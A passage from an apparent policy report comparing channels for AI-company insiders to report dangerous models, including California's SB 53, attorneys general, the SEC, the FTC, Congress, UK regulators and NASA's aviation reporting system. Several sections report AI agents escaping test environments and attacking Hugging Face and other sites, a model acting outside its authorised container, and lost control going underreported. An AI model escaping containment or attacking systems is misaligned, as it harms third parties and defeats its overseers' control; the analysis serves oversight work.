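| Duty to answer | Feedback within three to six months | None to the insider; yearly totals to Congress from 2028 |

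The last ten days would matter less under the other two bills. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the company and test the model before anyone used it, so the tester could take the records to someone in the same building. Colleagues would have little reason to notice the conversation if the evaluator talked to safety staff every day. In September 2026, before introducing the MONITOR Act, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

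Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues consider this close to what the Trump administration already requires in practice. If the tester's report arrived while the application was open, the regulator could wait to decide until the company had answered the report. Because the company wants to launch, it would have a strong reason to settle the question quickly.

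## Could state authorities or existing sectoral regulators do the job?

Congress has not yet created an AI regulator, but California already protects some employees of frontier developers who warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority about dangerous models. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can investigate companies and sue them. But the attorney general's job is to enforce the law, and a company may be able to release a dangerous model without breaking the law.

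### Who may report what under SB 53

Any employee in California may report a breach of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency. But only a "covered employee" has SB 53's protection for reporting a danger when nobody has broken the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester in the test case qualifies, but an engineer on another team who came across the same results might not.

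LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that courts may have to decide which employees the law protects. It could cover everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. It excludes contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted narrower wording in the last weeks of negotiations with industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

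The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

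- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, unless the other source is also an AI model.

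The law sets a threshold for the size of the harm but does not specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, and another is almost certain to contribute to 40. An employee could probably report the first model, if a court considered a 1 per cent risk "material", but not the second. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they cannot calculate whether a new kind of danger meets the threshold. It also notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however much damage the attack does.

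SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI knew of two companies that had publicly passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had also passed the revenue threshold. Safety staff at other well-known developers could not be sure that the law covered them. More companies have probably passed the thresholds since then, as models have grown.

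An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong case. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues. But the state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a negligible amount for a large developer.

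### Insiders report to one office and companies to another

Companies normally have 15 days to send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. If people are in imminent danger, companies must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

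An earlier version of the bill would have sent the companies' incident reports to the attorney general, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The final law sends them to OES, so a tester's warning to the attorney general and the company's own account may end up in different offices. Either office may forward incident reports and employees' reports to the other, but neither has to.

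This division could also lead a careless insider to report to the wrong office. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where any member of the public can report a critical safety incident in confidence. But SB 53 does not list OES among the recipients for a danger that breaks no law. An employee who reported such a danger there, reasonably assuming that a state portal for AI dangers was safe to use, could lose the law's protection.

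SB 53 directs insiders to the whistleblower hotline that the attorney general already ran for workers in every industry. The attorney general's staff refer calls to the responsible authority. This works for unpaid wages or an unsafe factory, where another agency has inspectors and rules to enforce. LawAI points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over dangerous models and that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, so the attorney general may have nobody to refer a call about one to.

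LawAI also objects that SB 53 does not require the attorney general to keep an insider's identity confidential. California's Labor Code does require this during the first review of a hotline call, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests. But an insider has no firm guarantee of confidentiality after that review.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it is unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This should rarely matter, because the law also protects disclosures to federal authorities, which include the federal attorney general. The law also requires the same official to report to the state legislature, which suggests it means California's.

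### Can the attorney general act if nobody has broken the law?

LawAI's most important criticism is that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. If no one has, SB 53 would protect the tester for making the report, but the attorney general could not act on it.

SB 53 indirectly makes many dangerous practices illegal, because a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test a model's biological capabilities before release, and managers skip the tests, the attorney general can sue. Insiders are well placed to know about such breaches. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group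 Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

This answer works only if the company's framework makes commitments specific enough that an enforcer could identify a breach. Companies write their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer can draft one that leaves the important decisions to managers' judgement. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

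California's attorney general also has powers that do not come from SB 53. In October 2025, after an investigation of about 18 months, Attorney General Rob Bonta won concessions from OpenAI over its plan to restructure. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the company agreed to prioritise safety and stay in California. Bonta negotiated these commitments without proving that OpenAI had broken any law. But most other frontier developers have never been charities, so the attorney general could not use this power against them.

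### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's first serious trial came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an OES official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and a model's deception counts as an incident under the law only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OES added that the legislature had never meant AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

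An OpenAI employee who had seen the danger in advance would also have struggled to use SB 53. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among its dangers, but the employee would have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Reporting that OpenAI was breaking its own framework, which must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls, might have been safer.

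Outsiders have tried to enforce California's AI safety law, SB 53, through publicity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

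The state's expertise has grown slowly. When the bill passed, Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* said this expertise "barely exists", citing an AIWI survey of staff at frontier developers. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. A unanimous result suggests a small or like-minded sample, but it fits other evidence that insiders expect to be ignored. OES has since hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, from the University of Oxford. He co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice.

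Nobody outside the government yet knows how many insiders have used the law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly anonymous totals of employees' reports, and OES must do the same for incidents. The law does not require either office to publish how many reports proved true or led to action.

### What California's suit against OpenAI shows about an attorney general's powers

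On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, although OES had decided that the attack was not reportable under SB 53. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than modern AI. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

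Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The unfair competition law also allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalty for one violation of SB 53 can be up to 400 times as large, so the court orders matter much more than the fines.

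During the investigation, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's staff that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. But Bonta complains that the company answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. An insider could have told investigators which documents to demand.

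OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether risky AI testing can be a public nuisance.

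The suit weakens LawAI's criticism, because it shows that an attorney general can find a legal basis outside SB 53 for acting on an AI danger. It does not show that an attorney general can act in time to prevent harm. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack, when the models had already shown they were dangerous by attacking a real company. With only a tester's warning, he would have had to convince a judge of a danger that had not yet caused harm.

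### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier developers, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Both states also have general whistleblower laws that cover dangers as well as breaches of the law and give insiders a wider choice of recipient. New York protects workers, including contractors, who report to almost any public body, such as an agency, a prosecutor or a legislature, though they must normally try to tell their employer first. Illinois protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency.

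An insider in either state is therefore less likely to lose protection by choosing the wrong office. New York's AI law also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, which would be a more natural recipient than a general hotline. But few insiders can benefit, because most of the relevant employees live in California. Protecting disclosures to any agency also doesn't oblige the agency to act on them.

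### The SEC and companies that sell shares

OpenAI's whistleblowers went to the SEC in 2024 because it polices contracts that stop people from reporting to it. They asked it to inspect the company's agreements, fine OpenAI for each unlawful one and tell employees they were free to speak. No enforcement case over the agreements has become public, but SEC investigations are confidential and can last years, so this does not prove that the agency ignored the complaint. OpenAI had already dropped the worst terms under pressure from the press.

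The SEC's reach grows when an AI developer lists its shares on a stock exchange. It can punish private companies for deceiving their investors, but a listed company has to publish regular accounts of its business and its main risks, which gives it many more opportunities to mislead people. Its employees also gain the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. And it must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

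These rules protect people who buy shares. If a listed developer told investors that its models could not help make biological weapons, but its own tests showed that they could, an insider could report the contradiction to the SEC. If the company had said nothing specific about this risk, the insider would have to argue that investors needed to know about it. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to reveal it unless the behaviour affects investors, consumers or private data.

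The SEC's usual remedy, making companies tell the market the truth, also fits badly because the information would reach anyone who might want to misuse the model. If a new model was already available, a statement that it can help with a weapon could attract those people.

### Shane Jones and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has received at least one well-known warning from an AI insider. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures from harmless requests. It also produced pictures of teenagers with guns and drugs. The tool used an OpenAI model.

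Jones reported this to Microsoft, which told Jones to raise it with OpenAI. OpenAI did not reply, so Jones published an open letter calling for it to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers then asked Jones to take the letter down. In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington, Microsoft's home state. On 6 March Jones wrote to the FTC and to Microsoft's board, and asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop presenting it as suitable for all ages.

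The FTC confirmed to CNBC that it had received the letter but declined to comment further and announced no action against the tool. Microsoft blocked several of the prompts within days, after CNBC had published examples. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, the details were safe to publish, and publicity led to changes sooner than the regulator did.

The complaint was well within the FTC's remit. The agency can act against deceptive practices, which Merken and Scarcella say could include hiding known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. It can also act against unfair practices that are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, so it can sometimes act before harm occurs. But it polices the whole consumer economy and has no duty to answer individual letters. If it did little about a product already on sale to families, an insider has little reason to expect a rapid response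 to a warning about a product not yet on sale.

### Which British regulators might count?

Britain's prescribed persons include several regulators whose work touches on AI. The data protection regulator can receive disclosures about a model that leaks personal information. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online safety law, so an insider might approach it about a chatbot that spreads illegal material. The Competition and Markets Authority deals with misleading claims to consumers, and the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in banks and insurers. Each is a sensible recipient for disclosures about its own subject, but none of those subjects covers what a terrorist could do with an advanced model.

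The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which supervises safety at work, may come closest. Its listed subjects include dangers to the public arising from people's work. British employers must also run their businesses so as not to expose the public to such dangers, as far as is reasonably practicable. Parliament wrote that duty in 1974 with factories and building sites in mind, but the wording does not exclude software. HSE also regulates laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, so it has some scientists with relevant expertise.

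However, local councils, not HSE, normally enforce health and safety law in offices. For an AI tester in a London office, the prescribed person for a biological weapons risk might therefore be the borough council. None of these British bodies is known to have acted on an insider's report about a dangerous capability.

### The test case between mandates

Suppose the tester works in San Francisco and calls the attorney general's hotline ten days before the release. SB 53 protects the call. The person who answers is unlikely to understand the test records and may look for another agency to take the case. The report is much more likely to be handled well if it reaches the lawyers who are suing OpenAI, because they know how developers test models and can call the company the same day. They may also send the report to the federal government, where CAISI's specialists could examine it.

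The lawyers would still need a legal claim. The managers have decided that the filters are good enough, and the company's framework may well leave that decision to them. A misleading safety report would break SB 53, but the company can publish the report on the same day as the model, so the clearest violation might not exist until the release. The lawyers could ask a judge for an emergency order, arguing that the model threatens the public. The judge would then have a few days to weigh disputed evidence about biology and software under a theory that no court has yet accepted for AI. The attorney general's best chance is probably that the company would agree to a delay rather than fight such a case in public.

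SB 53 would protect the same tester for going to the SEC or the FTC, since both are federal authorities. Neither is likely to do much within ten days. The SEC would ask whether the company had misled investors, and the FTC would ask whether it had misled or injured consumers. The managers have not yet told investors or consumers anything false, and the people in most danger may never have bought the company's shares or used its products.

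| Test | California's attorney general | SEC | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Good for safety staff in California, poor for contractors | The same under SB 53; elsewhere only for suspected breaches of securities law | The same under SB 53; no general protection elsewhere |
| Technical competence | Weak: needs outside experts | Strong on finance, weak on AI models | Partial: knows consumer technology |
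| Secure receipt | Partial: confidential at first, exempt from public records requests | Good: strict confidentiality and anonymous filing through a lawyer | Partial: no special channel for AI insiders |
| Power to act | Subpoenas and lawsuits, but cannot hold a release without a court | Can go to court if investors are misled | Can go to court over unfair or deceptive practices |
| Speed | Days for an emergency request to a judge, months for a normal case | No deadline | No deadline |
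| Independence | Good: voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor | Partial: the president appoints the commissioners | Partial: the president dismissed two commissioners in 2025 |
| Duty to answer | Yearly totals from 2027, nothing to the insider | Does not say how it used a tip | None |

In London, the tester could take the records to HSE and argue that the release would endanger the public. Inspectors can immediately stop an activity they believe risks serious injury, which neither Bonta nor the SEC can do without a judge. But an inspector would have to be willing to use this power against software for the first time, and HSE might first send the tester to the council. If the developer's headquarters in California controlled the release, a British order to the London office might not stop it.

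## Should the legislature receive the reports?

A legislature can investigate a danger even if nobody has broken a law, and it can question a regulator that has ignored the danger. But it has no inspectors to send into a laboratory and no power to block a model's release. It can only embarrass a company, press another authority to act, or pass a law.

### What Congress can do with a disclosure

Any member of Congress can write to a company, set a deadline and publish the questions, but the company is free to ignore them. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party controls that power and enforcement is slow. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee ordered Backpage, a website that ran prostitution ads, to hand over documents about how it screened ads. Backpage refused, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court. The Supreme Court declined to block the subpoena in September 2016,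 almost a year after the subcommittee issued it.

Committees can question witnesses under oath, in public or in private. They can ask an agency what it did with a warning and threaten its budget if the answer is poor. Congress can also change the law, as it did for the SEC 19 months after Madoff confessed and for the FDA three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx. To stop the release of a single model, Congress would have to pass a bill through both chambers and get the president's signature before the release date.

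### Who reads a report sent to Congress?

Congress has 535 voting members and no single office that receives reports. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, warns that each member's office has its own procedures and that even well-meaning staff may fail to keep an insider's confidence.

The House of Representatives has an Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which trains and advises the staff of members and committees but does not accept or investigate disclosures. *2025 Annual Report*, by Devine, Jones and colleagues, describes an office of four people who gave 258 consultations on individual cases in 2025. A third of House offices used none of its main services.

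The ombuds also helped to introduce encrypted ways of contacting Congress. House staff may now use the messaging app Signal. Members can request a secure form for their websites (Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, *Secure Whistleblower Communications Starter Pack*). These tools protect messages only in transit, so an employer that inspects the sender's phone may still find evidence of them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their Signal chats with an outside researcher (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

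Insiders with lawyers often write to both parties at once. In October 2026 lawyers for Jill Fields, a former FBI analyst, emailed a 12-page disclosure about investigations of protesters to the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a Senate subcommittee (the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026)). Writing to both makes it harder for either party to bury a report but doubles the number of offices that could leak it. Ordinary email would also be a poor way to send test records about biological weapons.

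American law protects reports to Congress unevenly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of shareholder fraud to a member of Congress. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", but a company could argue that a congressional committee is not one. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law, so it would probably not help the tester in the test case. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove some of this doubt by naming Congress as a recipient. According to his office, Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, has said that AI whistleblowers already come to him and that non-disclosure agreements deter others.

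### Members of the UK Parliament

A worker in Britain has a clearer right to approach a legislator. Since 2014 the government's list of prescribed persons has included members of the House of Commons, who may receive disclosures on any subject that the list assigns to another body. This could spare the tester in London from guessing whether a model's danger to the public is a matter for the Health and Safety Executive or the borough council, since an MP is a suitable recipient either way. No tribunal is known to have applied this rule to a disclosure about an AI model.

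Unlike most other prescribed persons, MPs do not have to publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive, so the total is not known. They also have no duty to investigate.

Committees of MPs can demand documents, but they have little power to punish a refusal and none over people abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, declined to appear before a Commons committee that was investigating disinformation. That November the committee learned that Ted Kramer, whose company was suing Facebook in California, was visiting London with some of Facebook's internal papers. A Commons official went to Kramer's hotel and ordered him to hand them over. The committee published about 250 pages in December, although a Californian judge had sealed them. An insider can therefore expect MPs to pursue evidence boldly when it is in Britain, but cannot rely on them to keep it secret.

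### The "urgent concern" procedure

Congress has a special route for receiving reports on secret matters. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general passes the report to the head of the agency, who must send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) explains that an urgent concern includes a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. It also includes lying to Congress about such an activity, and reprisals against someone who reports an urgent concern.

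The inspector general must tell the insider about each step within three days. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or reports it inaccurately, the insider may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow that person's instructions on protecting secrets. Courts cannot review how officials handle the complaint.

The best-known use of this procedure began on 12 August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden, a rival candidate.

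| Step | Time limit | Time taken in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general assesses the complaint and sends it to the head of the agency | 14 days | 14 days |
| Head of the agency sends it to the intelligence committees | 7 days | 30 days |

The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. But the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, asked the White House for advice, and its lawyers replied that executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret, covered much of the complaint. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) then concluded that the call was not an intelligence activity, so Maguire did not have to send the complaint to Congress. A council of inspectors general objected that the opinion undermined Atkinson's independence,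 according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019).

Congress found out because Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing what was in it. Maguire forwarded the complaint on 25 September, after the White House had released a record of the call. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Both votes largely followed party lines. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months after the acquittal. The current director's office argues that Atkinson relied on second-hand evidence and politically motivated witnesses (ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*).

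In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent. This removed the Justice Department's argument but left the head of the agency in control of the next step. Newsday reported that in May 2025 someone complained that the new director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had withheld access to classified information for political reasons. The inspector general's office did not find the allegation credible, so the person asked to go to the committees directly, which required security instructions from Gabbard herself.

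Senior members of Congress saw the complaint, heavily redacted, only on 2 February 2026. Three weeks later, Gabbard had still not given the whistleblower instructions, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). Klepper (2026) reported in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* that Gabbard's office denied any delay and said the classified details had made the review harder.

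Both complaints had to pass through an official who was accused or worked for the person accused. Inspectors general are also easier to remove than the procedure allows for. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump has fired nearly 20 of them.

Few AI insiders could use this route. An engineer who works on a developer's contract with an intelligence agency might qualify, but only to report a problem with the government's intelligence activities, which do not include the public release of a commercial model. Even if they did, a complaint handled within both deadlines could take 21 days to reach Congress, which in the test case would be 11 days after the release.

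### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal research. Some of it suggested that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen gave documents to the Wall Street Journal and Congress, and filed complaints with the SEC alleging that the company had misled investors. She testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. Facebook disputed her account of the research and said that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives.

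Facebook had already paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram in September, after the newspaper published its articles. The SEC has announced no enforcement case based on Haugen's complaints. Six weeks after the hearing, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, and in October 2023 dozens of them sued the company, by then renamed Meta.

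Congress was slower. The senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced a bill on children's online safety in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The British Parliament did better because it already had a draft law. Haugen gave evidence to the committee examining the draft in October 2021, and it became law two years later as the Online Safety Act.

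Unlike Haugen's documents, a record of how a model helps to make a pathogen would be unsafe for newspapers to print, and senators would need technical training to understand it.

### OpenAI's former staff in the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley held a Senate hearing with four people who had worked in or overseen AI companies. They included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the *Right to Warn* letter. Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models. He also warned that the company's newest model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

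OpenAI had released an early version of o1 five days before the hearing and had itself published this finding about biological threats. The testimony about it therefore publicized a known danger and came too late to affect the release. His account of weak security was more valuable, because only an insider could have given it.

Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill eight months later. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for government testing. Neither bill had become law by December 2026. The hearing probably helped persuade senators that insiders needed protection, but it did not give future insiders anyone to report to who had power over a release.

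### Congress's letters to AI companies in 2026

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face gave Congress an actual incident to investigate. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent security failures, including logs of the models' actions. Both companies replied, but neither released the logs. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026), Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said how often a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container in the past year.

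In September senators from both parties sent OpenAI their own questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). Blumenthal wrote after reading a newspaper report about the attack (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation, sent the company 16 questions and asked for a wide range of documents. He complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026).

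According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article co-written by Koch (2026), OpenAI also refused to tell legislators about other incidents when they asked. The public later learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked other websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Koch campaigns on behalf of AI insiders, but California's attorney general, using subpoenas, also found that OpenAI had lost control of its agents far more often than it had disclosed.

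Casar could not have issued a subpoena, because his party was in the minority. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again, this time about the three researchers it had fired. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. The members asked the company to explain what the three had shared, to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to continue a pause on its most capable models. They set a deadline of 13 November.

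The members also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar and his colleagues cited The New York Times for both claims, and noted that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the warnings. If either employee had gone to a committee, members could have asked OpenAI about its monitoring before the attack.

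### Independence, party politics and leaks

Congress is most useful when an agency is part of the problem. It answers to neither the regulator nor the company, and it can embarrass officials in public, as senators did when they had David Graham testify about the FDA. It can also take up a danger that no agency has authority over.

The legislature's record as a first recipient is much weaker. Graham testified after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, and Markopolos testified after Madoff had confessed. Hearings may come late partly because committees tend to investigate what is already in the news.

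Party politics can also determine whether people believe an insider. Torti (2026), in *You may be the key to oversight*, writes that civil servants are increasingly reluctant to report to Congress, and that one lawmaker accused a whistleblower of taking part in a "coordinated political strike". AI has divided the parties less than most subjects. For example, Hawley and Casar asked OpenAI similar questions within weeks of each other. This may not last, since Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on elections.

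Leaks are a more serious problem for AI than for most subjects. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later ruled that he could not be prosecuted for it. A member who read out a model's instructions for making a weapon would have the same protection. But the intelligence committees handle secrets every day and have secure rooms and staff with security clearances, so they would be a much safer choice than an ordinary member's office.

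Congress also has few people who could judge the evidence. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. The Government Accountability Office now has a science and technology team, but that team mostly writes long reports. Committee staff would probably have to ask CAISI or outside experts whether a tester was right.

Members of the legislature also don't have to answer an insider, keep a record of the report or pass it on. A member's office could lose a warning, as the FDA did with the Abbott complaint, and no inspector general would be responsible for finding out why.

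### The test case before a committee

Suppose the tester in San Francisco contacts the Senate Intelligence Committee ten days before the release. Staff could meet the tester in a secure room the next day and ask CAISI to examine the records. The chair could call the company's chief executive that week. Lying to a committee's investigation is a federal crime, so the executive could be prosecuted for falsely claiming that everybody agreed the filters were safe.

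If the company refused to delay, the committee could take several steps, but each would depend on someone else agreeing to act. It could issue a subpoena, but the release would come long before a court enforced it. It could announce a hearing on "unresolved safety concerns" without naming the hazard, and a company seeking government contracts or trying to influence an AI bill might then choose to delay the release. The committee could also press the Secretary of Commerce to improvise a restriction, as the government did with Anthropic's models in June.

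A question about biological weapons could identify the tester, as a request from AISI could, so the chair should ask about every recent safety decision instead.

In London, the tester could go to an MP on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has already pointed out that Britain lacks the power to halt a release. The MP could speak privately to the technology minister, who could ask AISI to test the model. If that failed, the MP could request an urgent question in the Commons. If the Speaker allowed it, a minister would have to answer the same day, but in public.

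| Test | US Congress | House of Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Uncertain for dangers that break no law | Good if the danger falls within another prescribed person's subjects |
| Technical competence | Weak: relies on outside experts | Weak: relies on outside experts |
| Secure receipt | Good in the intelligence committees, variable elsewhere | Variable: each MP decides |
| Power to act | Subpoenas and publicity, but no power to stop a release | Publicity and pressure on ministers, but no power to stop a release |
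| Speed | Days for a call or letter, up to a year to enforce a subpoena | Days for a question to a minister |
| Independence | Good from agencies, weak from party politics | Partial: the governing party has a majority on most committees |
| Duty to answer | None | None |

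## Would an independent body be better than any of these?

An independent recipient would neither regulate AI developers nor depend on them. Insiders might trust it more than an official who has approved a model or a politician who wants the industry to grow. *A Right to Warn* calls for a similar channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. American aviation has had such a body for 50 years.

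### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to TWA.

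The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a safety reporting program in 1975. But it could also fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that this role would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program". It therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

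The system received about 400 reports a month at first. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 in 2023, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the number now generally exceeds 10,000 a month. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports in February 2026. Most of the others came from private pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

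### How NASA removes names, and what pilots get in return

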